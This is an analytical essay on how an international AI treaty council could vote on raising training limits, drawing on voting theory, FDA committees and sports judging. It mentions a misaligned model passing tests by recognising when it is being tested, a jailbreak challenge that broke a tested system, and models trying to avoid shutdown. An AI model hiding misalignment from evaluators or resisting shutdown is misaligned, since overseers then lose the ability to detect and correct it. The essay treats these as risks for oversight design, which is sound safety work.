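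Public knowledge of the AI race is therefore harmful if states can only make claims, but useful if they can show evidence. When they can, a state's declaration of interests helps the others interpret its silence. The two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose also looks better when states can show evidence, because neither government would need to hide a reassuring result to keep its veto. On a council of fifteen, the benefit of requiring unanimity may not outweigh the harm, because every state that would lose from approval, no matter how safe the AI was, would also have a veto.

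The argument from silence works only if everyone knows that the silent state has a result. Suppose there is an 80% chance that an eager state ran a test, and the state would reveal only a "safe" result. If a test is correct with probability p = 0.8, the state's silence lowers the probability of adequacy from 50% to 30%, whereas a proven "unsafe" result would lower it to 20%. Uncertainty about whether a state ran a test therefore helps those hiding bad news and casts unfair suspicion on those that never ran one. States could remove this uncertainty by entering each test in a shared register before they run it.

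### Which AI safety evidence could be verified

*Deliberation with Partially Verifiable Information* (Mathis, 2006), an earlier version of the model, gives a more specific condition for unanimity's advantage, which is that members must be able to certify information that favours changing the status quo. For the council, this means evidence that alignment is adequate. Adequate alignment is harder to prove than danger because a state has to show that it looked thoroughly and left nothing out, while one failure that others can reproduce is enough to demonstrate danger.

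| Evidence | How another state could check it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Complete test logs | Score the transcripts again and compare them with the register | Whether the developer ran other tests in secret |
| Test results | Have its own evaluators repeat the tests on the same model | Faults that the tests don't look for |
| Findings about a model's internal workings | Examine the model's weights, the numbers that training has set | What the findings imply about behaviour |
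| Intelligence about a foreign laboratory | Rarely possible without exposing the source | Nearly everything |
| "Our scientists are satisfied" | Question the scientists | Whether they are saying what they believe |

A log is much more useful if outsiders know it is complete. A developer that runs twenty sets of tests and publishes only the best one gives a false picture, even if the published results are genuine. The register deals with this unless the developer runs tests without registering them, which inspectors might detect from the computing time the tests use.

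A second team rerunning a test must know that it has the same model. The developer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. Models don't always respond identically, so the team should compare failure rates, not single answers. If a government reports one failure in 500 runs and the second team finds twelve, chance is not a plausible explanation. The teams may have used different settings, which they can check by comparing logs.

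Evaluators need many runs even when everybody is honest. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 runs without a failure. To rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, they would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. The council would have to pay for these runs before it could treat a clean record as strong evidence.

With direct access to a model's weights, evaluators can look for evidence that its behaviour in tests might not reveal. They could examine what happens inside the model, or train it further to see whether it has abilities it doesn't normally display. But whoever copies the weights has the model, so a leading country won't hand them to a rival. Visiting evaluators could instead work under supervision on the developer's machines, though they would have to trust that those machines were running the model they came to examine.

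More than one outsider should repeat each important test. Meirowitz (2005) considers a wide range of institutions and finds that members who expect to be in the minority have an incentive to misrepresent their information. If fewer than three participants observe some of the relevant information, and members' preferences are not highly correlated, no institution can fully combine what members know and want without payments between them. A third evaluator also helps when two contradict each other, because the council can't otherwise tell which is wrong. The third can usually settle the matter unless two of the three are allies.

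Verification shows that a state has reported its signal truthfully, but not that the signal is right. A badly aligned model that recognises when it is being tested may pass every honest rerun of the tests. The council is also voting on systems that nobody has trained yet, so evaluators can only check evidence about smaller ones. Governments have to judge how far that evidence applies at ten times the computing power, and they can slant that judgement without falsifying any logs.

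### Whether the quota still matters after discussion

If states can talk as much as they like before they vote, the same outcomes are possible under most quotas. Gerardi and Yariv (2006), in *Deliberative Voting*, prove this for every quota except one vote and unanimity. On a council of fifteen, the result covers all quotas from 2 to 14.

A neutral mediator could ask each state to report its signal, then tell all fifteen to vote the same way. With a quota of eight or eleven, no single state can change the result if the other fourteen obey, so it has no reason to disobey. Whether it reports its signal honestly depends on how the mediator uses the reports, not on the quota. Any outcome that states can reach with a quota of eight is therefore also possible with eleven. Under unanimity, a state told to vote yes can block approval by voting no, so some of these outcomes are no longer possible.

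Gerardi and Yariv use an example with four voters to show the difference that talking makes. In a version with states as the voters, each has a competence of 0.75, two have a threshold of 0.4 and two have a threshold of 0.6. With a quota of two, there is an equilibrium in which three states follow their signals and the fourth, a cautious one, always votes no. The council then approves if at least two of the three hold "safe" signals. Getting the same result with a quota of three would require the fourth state always to vote yes, but it would refuse when its own signal was "unsafe". Its vote would then be decisive only if there were two "safe" and two "unsafe" signals, which puts the probability of adequacy at 50%, below its threshold of 0.6. If the states can talk first, they can reach the same result by all voting the same way.

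An impartial mediator is convenient but not essential. In an earlier draft, *Putting Your Ballot Where Your Mouth Is* (2004), Gerardi and Yariv found that one round of public discussion was enough to make the same set of outcomes possible.

The theorem is of limited use to treaty drafters because it shows which outcomes are possible but doesn't guarantee that the council will reach a good one. The construction also has states voting for decisions they dislike because their votes won't change the result, while a government may have to defend its vote at home. Gerardi and Yariv can avoid relying on such votes if no member supports one side whatever the evidence. They note that American courts question prospective jurors to exclude such people, but nobody could screen governments on a council this way. The quota therefore still matters, because it determines how many committed opponents it takes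 to block every proposal.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) had groups decide by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. Members had common interests in some groups and conflicting interests in others. Without discussion, the results differed significantly between the rules, in the direction theory predicts. Discussion made those differences much smaller and improved decisions throughout.

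In the jury experiment by Guarnaschelli and her colleagues, though, subjects revealed their clues in a straw poll less fully than Coughlan's model predicts. Governments have more practice at misleading each other, so they would probably be even less candid.

### Polls when some states have already decided

Committed states would take part in a straw poll too. Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Two-Round Voting*, study a poll followed by a binding majority vote, with the same mix of committed and persuadable voters as in their earlier work. The committed voters support their side in both rounds. The rest report their signals in the poll, update their beliefs from the total, and then vote for what now looks best. In a large electorate, these strategies are very nearly an equilibrium, even against groups that coordinate, and they almost always lead to the decision a majority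 would want if it knew the truth. The result requires that neither committed camp exceed half the voters.

In the earlier council, four states are committed to each side and seven follow the evidence. Suppose those seven have a threshold of 0.9. Without a poll, a simple majority produces false approvals and false refusals at the same rate, 13%. If the council holds a poll first, the seven can subtract the four committed supporters from the yes answers and approve only if at least five "safe" signals remain. The seven then vote together, so they decide the result. False approvals fall to 3% and false refusals rise to 35%. If a false approval is nine times as bad as a false refusal, the poll halves the expected loss without any change to the treaty's quota.

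The seven must know how many supporters are committed. If there are five and the seven subtract only four, they will mistake four "safe" signals from the remaining states for five, and approve. The theorems are also about large numbers of voters, and seven signals are too few to reveal the truth reliably.

Committed states do limited damage here because the others can discount their reports and all want the same thing. States that agree in some cases but not in others are a harder problem. *Deliberation and Voting* (Odora, 2025) shows that when interests partly conflict in this way, truthful communication is not an equilibrium under any voting rule once the electorate is large enough.

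This may be because a large group that shares its signals honestly will know almost exactly how safe the system is. One more report can then change the decision only in borderline cases, where the voters disagree. In a group of three, a lie can also cause a mistake that the liar would regret, as it did in the majority-rule example. A council of fifteen is somewhere in between, so its designer shouldn't assume that members will benefit from reporting honestly.

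### A procedure for the council

The council should learn as much as it can from evidence that others can check, and rely on unsupported statements only for what that evidence doesn't cover. This suggests four steps.

1. Disclose. Each state enters its tests in the shared register before running them, and gives the other members the complete logs afterwards. If a state withholds a registered result, the others should presume that it goes against the position that state is arguing for.

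2. Rerun. Evaluators from at least three states, not all of them allies, repeat the most important tests on the same version of the model. They submit their findings separately. This could take weeks, and the draft treaty allows only 24 hours before a vote, so the reruns must be finished before the proposal reaches the council.

3. Hold a straw poll. The members first agree on an estimate of the risk from the evidence they have all seen. Each state then answers whether its remaining private evidence, such as intelligence, makes loss of control more or less likely than that estimate. If the poll asked about all the evidence, the same logs could count fifteen times. All the states answer at once, so that none can adjust its report to fit the others'.

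4. Vote. The states can now answer the precise question of whether the probability of losing control is below the limit in the treaty. Since they now share most of their evidence, the quota's main job is to stop a few committed or mistaken states from deciding the result.

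## Ballots, expert panels and rewards for accuracy

After states have shown each other their tests and held a straw poll, a treaty must still specify who judges whether AI is safe enough, how they vote, and whether they are rewarded for being right. A good rule can remove a state's reason to misreport its assessment, but it may also create a new reason to do so.

### Separating the estimate from the risk limit

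Judging whether AI is safe enough requires estimating the risk and deciding how much risk to accept, and a treaty could give these two tasks to different bodies. A panel of experts would estimate the probability that developers lose control of a system trained under the proposed limit, and the states would set the maximum acceptable probability. If the estimate was below that maximum, training could scale up.

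Finke describes an expert council of this kind. The parties would appoint it, it would meet regularly, and they would relax the agreement only with its approval. It might estimate the probability of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement in force. (Finke writes that the agreement would end if keeping it made extinction much less likely, which must be a slip for the opposite.) Governments may disagree with the experts about which harms matter most or how much caution is right, so Finke expects them to see such a council as a limit on their sovereignty and be less willing to join.

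If the states set the risk limit themselves, they no longer have to accept the experts' degree of caution. The panel could also publish separate estimates for loss of control, misuse and mass unemployment, and leave governments to weigh them.

The states should set the limit on risk before the panel reports its estimate. Once a government knows that the estimate is 0.8%, it knows that a limit of 0.5% would mean refusal and a limit of 1% would mean approval, so national advantage may decide its choice. Years earlier, it can't tell which limit will favour it. But if the estimate is binding, governments will pressure the panel instead. Codex members could accept JECFA's science on zilpaterol and still vote against the limits, and fewer might have accepted it if that had bound them to vote in favour.

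Finke also considers asking the experts narrower questions. The parties could list problems they regard as central to safe development, much as mathematicians listed the Millennium Prize Problems, and ask the experts only whether anyone has solved them. One candidate is building an AI system with mathematically provable limits on its behaviour. Another is giving a complete account of the concepts a model uses to produce its outputs.

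Such questions are easier to answer, but a system can meet a narrow condition without being safe. Finke cites a system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours, and none of them got harmful output on all ten test cases. When the challenge was open to anyone, several people managed all ten within five days. This system would have met a treaty condition that required only the first result. Finke recommends none of these conditions and considers none sufficient alone.

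### Who appoints the experts

Governments could each nominate an expert, or a central body such as the treaty's secretariat could choose them all. Sport offers some evidence on the difference, because judges from competing countries score the same performance. *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014) compares two sports that choose their judges differently. In figure skating, national federations picked the Olympic judges, and those who had favoured their compatriots were more likely to be chosen. Ski jumping chose its judges centrally, and biased judges were less likely to go to the Olympics.

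But central appointment doesn't remove the bias. Amsterdam Business School's *Do preferences rather than performance decide who becomes an Olympic champion?* (2022) reports that ski jumpers with a compatriot on the jury gain at least 0.3 style points, enough to change almost 20% of final rankings. The researchers suggest that judges should not score athletes from their own country, or that juries should have more than five members. Braeunig's *National bias in international sports judging* (2025) reviews many such remedies and finds that they have limited effect and often cause other problems. For example, a larger panel is more likely to include a compatriot.

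When an AI panel examines a particular model, it could apply the first suggestion by excluding experts from the developer's country. But Braeunig also describes judges who mark down their compatriots' rivals, so excluding American experts from an assessment of an American model would do little good if Chinese experts remained. The rule also can't help with the final estimate, because a higher training limit affects developers everywhere.

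Experts who serve in a personal capacity take no instructions from their governments, but this matters little if a government can end an expert's career at home. The treaty could reduce that dependence by paying the experts itself, giving them single long terms, and barring them from jobs with frontier developers for some years afterwards. It would also have to prevent the appointing body from choosing experts whose answers it already knows. The secretariat could draw up a long list, let each state strike out one name, and choose the panel by lot from the rest.

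### Open and secret ballots

A secret ballot makes votes harder to buy. In the earlier bribery example, a payment of 0.4 was enough to buy a state's yes vote, even though that vote would leave the state 6 worse off if it decided the result. If the ballot is secret, the state can take the money and vote no. The buyer can still promise to pay if the council approves, but then the state's vote affects the payment only when it is decisive, so the promise has to exceed 6, about fifteen times the earlier price.

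On a small council, however, the tally can reveal how states voted. A fifteen-to-nil result shows how every state voted, and a buyer who paid eight states to vote yes and sees only seven yes votes knows that at least one broke its promise. The council could announce only whether the proposal passed, but that would hide the margin, which is useful evidence about alignment.

Secrecy also prevents parliaments from holding their governments to account, and nobody can later check which governments judged well. Experts, however, may need protection from their own governments. One reasonable arrangement would be an open ballot for states, which answer to their citizens, and a secret ballot for experts.

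Figure skating has tried both open and secret marking. After vote-trading scandals at the 1998 and 2002 Olympics, the International Skating Union stopped revealing which judge gave which mark. It hoped to disrupt collusion by preventing judges from proving that they had kept their side of a bargain, but the change also prevented outsiders from monitoring them. *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (Zitzewitz, 2014) measures bias by how much a skater gains from having a compatriot on the panel, which includes both favouritism and traded votes. This gain rose slightly after the reforms. The union had also changed other parts of the judging system, so the rise can't be attributed to anonymity alone, but secrecy clearly didn't solve the problem.

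The union made the marks attributable again in the 2016–17 season, saying this would let it trace bias. BuzzFeed News' *The Edge* then analysed scores from more than 1,600 performances at major international competitions up to December 2017. On average, judges gave skaters from their own country an advantage of 3.4 points compared with the rest of the panel. Open marks exposed the bias but did not end it. Exposure deters judges only if somebody punishes them, and a national federation that benefits from the bias has little reason to do so.

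### Voting at the same time

Members who vote in turn can copy each other. To prevent this, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) changed the voting procedure in 2007 for the committees of outside experts it consults about difficult drugs and medical devices. Members had been announcing their votes and reasons one after another, but under the new rules they vote simultaneously and give their reasons afterwards. Urfalino and Costa (2010) point out in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* that the votes remained public, so the reform is a test of simultaneous voting, not of secrecy.

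Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the reform to estimate how much experts had copied earlier votes. About half of the experts were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. They did so in only 9% of the sequential votes, presumably because they often agreed with the earlier voters anyway.

In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou analysed the transcripts of 563 meetings held between 1999 and 2016. The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26% when members could no longer see their colleagues' votes before casting their own. After allowing for differences between committees and products, the estimated fall was smaller, to 32%. Broader discussion accounted for more than half of that estimated fall. Members had more reason to ask what their colleagues knew, and the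 share of questions addressed to other members rose from 8.0% to 9.9%. Quieter members also spoke more.

The recommendations seem to have improved as well. Of the drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved, 6 of 70 from before the reform later left the market for reasons of safety or efficacy, compared with 5 of 145 from after it. Of those that entered the market without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind, 14 of 43 from before the reform later received one, compared with 6 of 68 from after it. The committees recommended 67% of drugs before the reform and 72% after it, so they hadn't simply become stricter.

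Chan and Markou had no control group because all the committees changed at about the same time. The FDA was also tightening its rules on conflicts of interest. Drugs approved later had less time for safety problems to emerge. When the researchers corrected for this, the fall in new boxed warnings remained statistically significant, but the fall in withdrawals did not.

Simultaneous voting doesn't prevent early speakers from influencing the rest. RAPS (2013), a society for regulatory specialists, reported on Broniatowski and Magee's study of an FDA panel for heart devices. Members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted simultaneously. Perhaps the early speakers had already persuaded their colleagues. An AI council could at least draw the speaking order by lot.

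Canen and Iaryczower (2024) also studied the FDA's committees in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*. They found that deliberation makes decisions significantly more accurate, but that changing the rules for deliberation or the committee's membership doesn't always help.

Voting in turn can even be better when some members know much more than others. Alpern and Chen (2021), in *Optimizing Voting Order on Sequential Juries*, study experts who want their own votes to be correct. Suppose three experts, judging alone, are right 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. If they vote simultaneously, their majority is right 83% of the time. If the best expert votes second, the third can side with the best expert whenever the first two disagree, and the majority is right 90% of the time.

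The best expert shouldn't vote first if the others are nearly as good. Suppose three experts are right 70%, 70% and 75% of the time. If the best expert votes first, the other two will copy that vote, and the majority will be right only 75% of the time. If the best expert votes second, or everybody votes at once, the majority will be right 80.5% of the time. Alpern and Chen assume that experts care only about accuracy. But a government that votes late with a national advantage at stake would know whether its vote was decisive and could demand concessions in return, so simultaneous voting is safer for states.

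### Putting probabilities on the ballot

States could also report a probability of losing control instead of voting yes or no. If the council averages the reports, one exaggerated figure can distort the result. For example, if fourteen states report 2% and one reports 100%, the average is 8.5%. The median, which is the middle report when all fifteen are ranked from lowest to highest, is still 2%.

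The median also gives states less reason to exaggerate. Suppose a state estimates the risk at 0.5% and the median is 2%. Reporting 0% would not change the median, because the state is already below it. The state can move the median only by reporting more than 2%, which would push the result further from its own estimate.

This argument requires each state to prefer a published figure as close as possible to its honest estimate. A state that wants approval whatever the danger would prefer a published risk of zero and would report zero. The median limits the damage from a few such states. If four of the fifteen report zero, the published figure is the fourth-lowest of the eleven honest reports instead of the middle one. If eight report zero, the published figure is zero.

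The argument also assumes that a state's estimate doesn't depend on what the others know. In the earlier case of fifteen separate "safe" signals, the median estimate of the risk would be 30%, although the signals together imply a risk of about 1 in 330,000. The states must therefore share their evidence before they report.

A rule that multiplied the odds from each state's separate evidence would use all of it without prior discussion, but it would be easy to manipulate. Fourteen "safe" signals give odds of about 140,000 to one in favour of adequacy. A single state that claimed evidence of a million to one against would outweigh them. The council could prevent this by capping the weight of each report. If each state's cap matches its competence and every state reports at its cap, the result is the quota formula.

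The median also loses its special advantage if the council compares it with a fixed cut-off. The median of fifteen reports is below 1% exactly when at least eight states report less than 1%, so this is equivalent to a yes-or-no vote by simple majority. To reproduce a quota of eleven, the council would use the eleventh-lowest report. The full set of figures is still more informative than a tally because it shows how far each state was from the cut-off.

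The median works better for choosing the risk limit. A government that would accept a 1% risk will usually prefer a limit of 2% to one of 10%, and it knows how cautious it is without seeing the others' evidence. Each state could name its preferred limit before the panel reports, and the treaty could adopt the median. For more caution, it could adopt the fifth-lowest limit, which at least eleven of the fifteen states would consider strict enough or too strict. Under either rule, a state gains nothing by exaggerating how strict or loose a limit it wants.

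### A veto separate from the no vote

Under unanimity, a state that votes no both reports its doubts and blocks the proposal, so it may vote yes despite an "unsafe" signal. A ballot with the options yes, no and veto lets a state report its doubts without vetoing the proposal. The proposal passes if it has enough yes votes and no state vetoes it.

In *Get Rid of Unanimity* (2014), Laurent Bouton, Aniol Llorente-Saguer and Frédéric Malherbe argue that majority rule with a veto is better than unanimity when members sometimes have a private reason to oppose one of the options. This is how Kattwinkel and Winter summarise their argument in *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (2026).

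The fifteen-state council could set a quota of eleven and give every member a veto. A neutral state with an "unsafe" signal would vote no but wouldn't need its veto, because it would itself want approval if eleven others had "safe" signals. Suppose each state also has a 2% chance of a national objection that no evidence about safety could overcome. About 26% of proposals would then face at least one veto, and the council would approve about 38% of safe proposals. Under unanimity, it would approve only about 4% of them, even without such objections.

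The veto works badly if objections are common. One committed opponent could block every proposal, and a state could threaten a veto to extract compensation. The treaty might require two vetoes to block a proposal, or let a veto delay approval for a year instead of preventing it. Either change would weaken the protection that makes reluctant states willing to sign.

### Paying for accuracy

A *proper scoring rule* rewards forecasters so that they expect to do best by reporting what they believe. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a government believes an event has a 10% chance of happening.

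| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Score the government should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.9604 | 0.0004 | 0.0964 |
| 10% | 0.8100 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 |
| 30% | 0.4900 | 0.0900 | 0.1300 |

The honest forecast has the lowest expected score. In general, if the government believes the probability is b and reports f, its expected score is

b(1 − b) + (f − b)².

The report doesn't affect the first term. The second term is zero only if the report is honest, and otherwise grows with the square of the gap between what is reported and what is believed.

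These rewards are small compared with what a country can gain from approval. Suppose that a fund pays each government $1 billion multiplied by one minus its Brier score. A government that believes the risk is 10% but reports 2% then loses $6.4 million on average. If the lower figure makes approval five percentage points more likely, and approval is worth $20 billion to the country's industry, the lie gains the industry $1 billion on average. To deter it, the fund would have to multiply the payment by about 156.

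Small lies cost even less. If the cut-off is 1% and a government honestly puts the risk at 1.1%, reporting 0.9% costs it an average of $4,000 out of a possible $1 billion, although that report may decide the vote. Han and colleagues note that such methods require participants to be indifferent to the outcome, while voters usually care about it. The methods also use payments, which ordinary votes do not. They suit an expert panel better, if its members have no stake in the companies whose training they assess.

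A scoring rule also needs an outcome to score. If the council refuses a proposal, nobody learns whether training at the higher limit would have gone wrong. If it approves and humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to make or receive the payment. A forecaster who cares only about the payment should put the risk of extinction at zero, because that forecast earns the most whenever the fund can pay.

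### When the answer may never be known

The *surprisingly popular* method can be used without knowing the outcome. Each state answers yes or no and predicts what share of the states will answer yes. The council chooses the answer that receives more support than the states predicted on average.

The method is useful when most states may make the same mistake. Suppose that alignment tests clear 90% of adequate systems but also 60% of inadequate ones, and that the prior odds are even. A majority of states will probably answer yes in either case. A state with a "safe" result should predict that 78% of states will answer yes, and one with an "unsafe" result should predict 66%. If the system is inadequate, about nine of the fifteen states (60%) answer yes, but the average prediction is 73%. No is therefore the surprisingly popular answer, and the council refuses.

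For fifteen honest states, the surprisingly popular method amounts to requiring twelve yes votes. The council would approve 9% of inadequate systems, compared with 79% under simple majority, and refuse 6% of adequate ones. A designer who knew the error rates could set that quota directly, but with the surprisingly popular method only the states need to know them.

But states can lie in their predictions too. In the example with nine yes answers, three states that want approval could predict that nobody will answer yes. The average prediction would fall from 73% to 58%, so yes would become surprisingly popular and the council would approve. The median prediction would be 66%, so the council would still refuse if it used the median instead.

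Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* turns the same idea into a payment. It rewards an answer that is more common than the group predicted, and predictions that are close to the actual shares. The first reward is the logarithm of the answer's actual share divided by the geometric average of its predicted shares. With nine yes answers and six no answers, each state that answered no earns 0.42 and each that answered yes loses 0.20.

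A state doesn't know these totals when it answers. But its own signal leads it to think that signal is more common than a state with the opposite signal would expect. So in a large group where the others are honest, it expects to earn the most by telling the truth. As with any payment for accuracy, this works only if the state doesn't care much more about the council's decision than about the payment.

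According to Han and colleagues, Schoenebeck and Tao have adapted the surprisingly popular method to strategic voters with different preferences. With their version, even groups that coordinate gain almost nothing by lying when the electorate is large. Fifteen states with large national interests may be too few for this to help.

### Building a record from nearer events

A council could learn more about its members' judgement by asking them to forecast events that it can check within months. It could ask whether three outside teams will find a failure rate above 1% when they repeat a developer's test, whether a new model's performance on dangerous tasks will exceed the level predicted from smaller models, or whether any developer will report next year that a deployed model tried to avoid shutdown. A state has much less to gain by lying about these questions than about the training limit,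 so even a small reward for accuracy may keep it honest.

Such a record can reveal bias. Suppose a state forecasts a 2% chance for each of a hundred independent events, and ten of them happen. If the forecasts were right, ten or more events would happen in fewer than one in ten thousand such series. The council could reasonably give that state's reassurances less weight. It could also use measured competence instead of guesses in the quota formula, at least for questions of the same kind.

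The council would have to choose the events carefully. A developer can influence its own test results, and the answers to a hundred questions about one model may depend on only a few independent facts. Skill at forecasting next year's test results may be weak evidence of skill at judging systems ten times larger. A government could also forecast honestly for years, win the council's trust, and then lie in the one vote that decides the race. A government has more reason to protect its good record by staying honest if it expects to need that record again, which is an argument for raising the training limit in small steps.

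### The best rule for states that all favour approval

Kattwinkel and Winter study which rule is best when all the members have the same bias. In their model, a designer, such as the parties that draft the treaty, commits to a rule in advance. The members receive independent signals and share a lower risk threshold than the designer's. The designer can use any procedure, including questioning the members one at a time.

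They prove that the designer can do no better than a suitable vote in which only the number of yes votes matters. The designer can get the decisions it would make if it knew all the signals only if it would never disagree with the members about what those signals justify. Otherwise, the best rule approves a proposal when the number of yes votes falls within a certain interval, sometimes with a lottery at either end. If the designer's threshold is high enough, any such rule that responds to the votes must reject some proposals for having too many yes votes.

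Suppose the treaty's threshold is 0.99, but each of the fifteen states has a threshold of only 0.9 because approval would help its industry. At even prior odds and a competence of 0.7, the states want approval after nine "safe" signals, while the treaty requires eleven. With a quota of eleven, a state with an "unsafe" signal is decisive when ten others vote yes. If the others follow their signals, the probability of adequacy is then 0.986. This is above the state's threshold but below the treaty's, so the state would vote yes. In equilibrium, states with an "unsafe" signal vote yes about one time in eight.

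The table compares two ordinary quotas with the best rule for this council, which follows from Kattwinkel and Winter's conditions.

| Rule | False approvals | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Quota of 10 | 0.53% | 26% |
| Quota of 11 | 0.71% | 36% |
| Approve with 10 to 12 yes votes, with 13 in 77% of cases, and otherwise refuse | 0.37% | 33% |

If a false approval is 99 times as bad as a false refusal, the quota of eleven is slightly worse than refusing every proposal. The interval rule does best because it makes a false yes vote risky. Such a vote might win approval when nine other states vote yes, but it might also raise the total from twelve to thirteen, or from thirteen to fourteen, and lose an approval that the state wanted. At the best interval the two effects balance, so the state has no reason to lie. Refusing proposals with such high support does little harm, because few safe proposals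 receive it.

The Sanhedrin's rule against unanimous convictions works in a similar way, although Dewan explains it as protection against capture. An AI council would find such a rule hard to use. States that talked before the vote could share their signals, agree that they wanted approval, and arrange for exactly eleven of them to vote yes. Kattwinkel and Winter cite Ali and Bohren's finding that a designer can gain by banning discussion if very high yes totals lead to refusal, but a ban would lose the evidence that discussion brings out. The theorem also leaves out committed states and assumes that everybody leans the same way by the same known amount, whereas a real council would probably include governments that lean towards refusal. Few governments could explain to the public why a fourteenth yes vote had turned an approval into a refusal.

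### Which rule suits which conditions

| Rule | It elicits sincere assessments when | It fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, with the risk limit set beforehand | Experts don't depend on governments or developers for their appointment or their next job | Governments fill it with allies or refuse to accept its estimate |
| Open ballot | Voters answer to people who reward accuracy | Allies or paymasters punish an honest vote |
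| Secret ballot | Voters fear pressure, and the tally doesn't reveal individual votes | Voters are biased without any pressure |
| Simultaneous vote | Members want the right answer but might copy each other | States are committed whatever they hear, or early speakers dominate the discussion |
| Median of reported probabilities | States have shared their evidence and want the result close to their own estimates | States care only about which side of a cut-off the result falls |
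| Suitable quota with a separate veto | States share a risk threshold and rarely have other objections | Committed opponents veto every proposal |
| Proper scoring rule | Somebody will observe the outcome, and forecasters have little stake in the decision | National advantage exceeds the reward, or a catastrophe prevents payment |
| Surprisingly popular answer or truth serum | States know how their tests err and don't coordinate, and few care more about the decision than the reward | States misreport their predictions to change the result |
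| Record of checkable forecasts | States expect to need their reputation again | One decision is worth more than the reputation |
| Approval only within an interval of yes votes | All states lean towards approval by the same known amount and can't talk first | States coordinate their votes, or some are committed |
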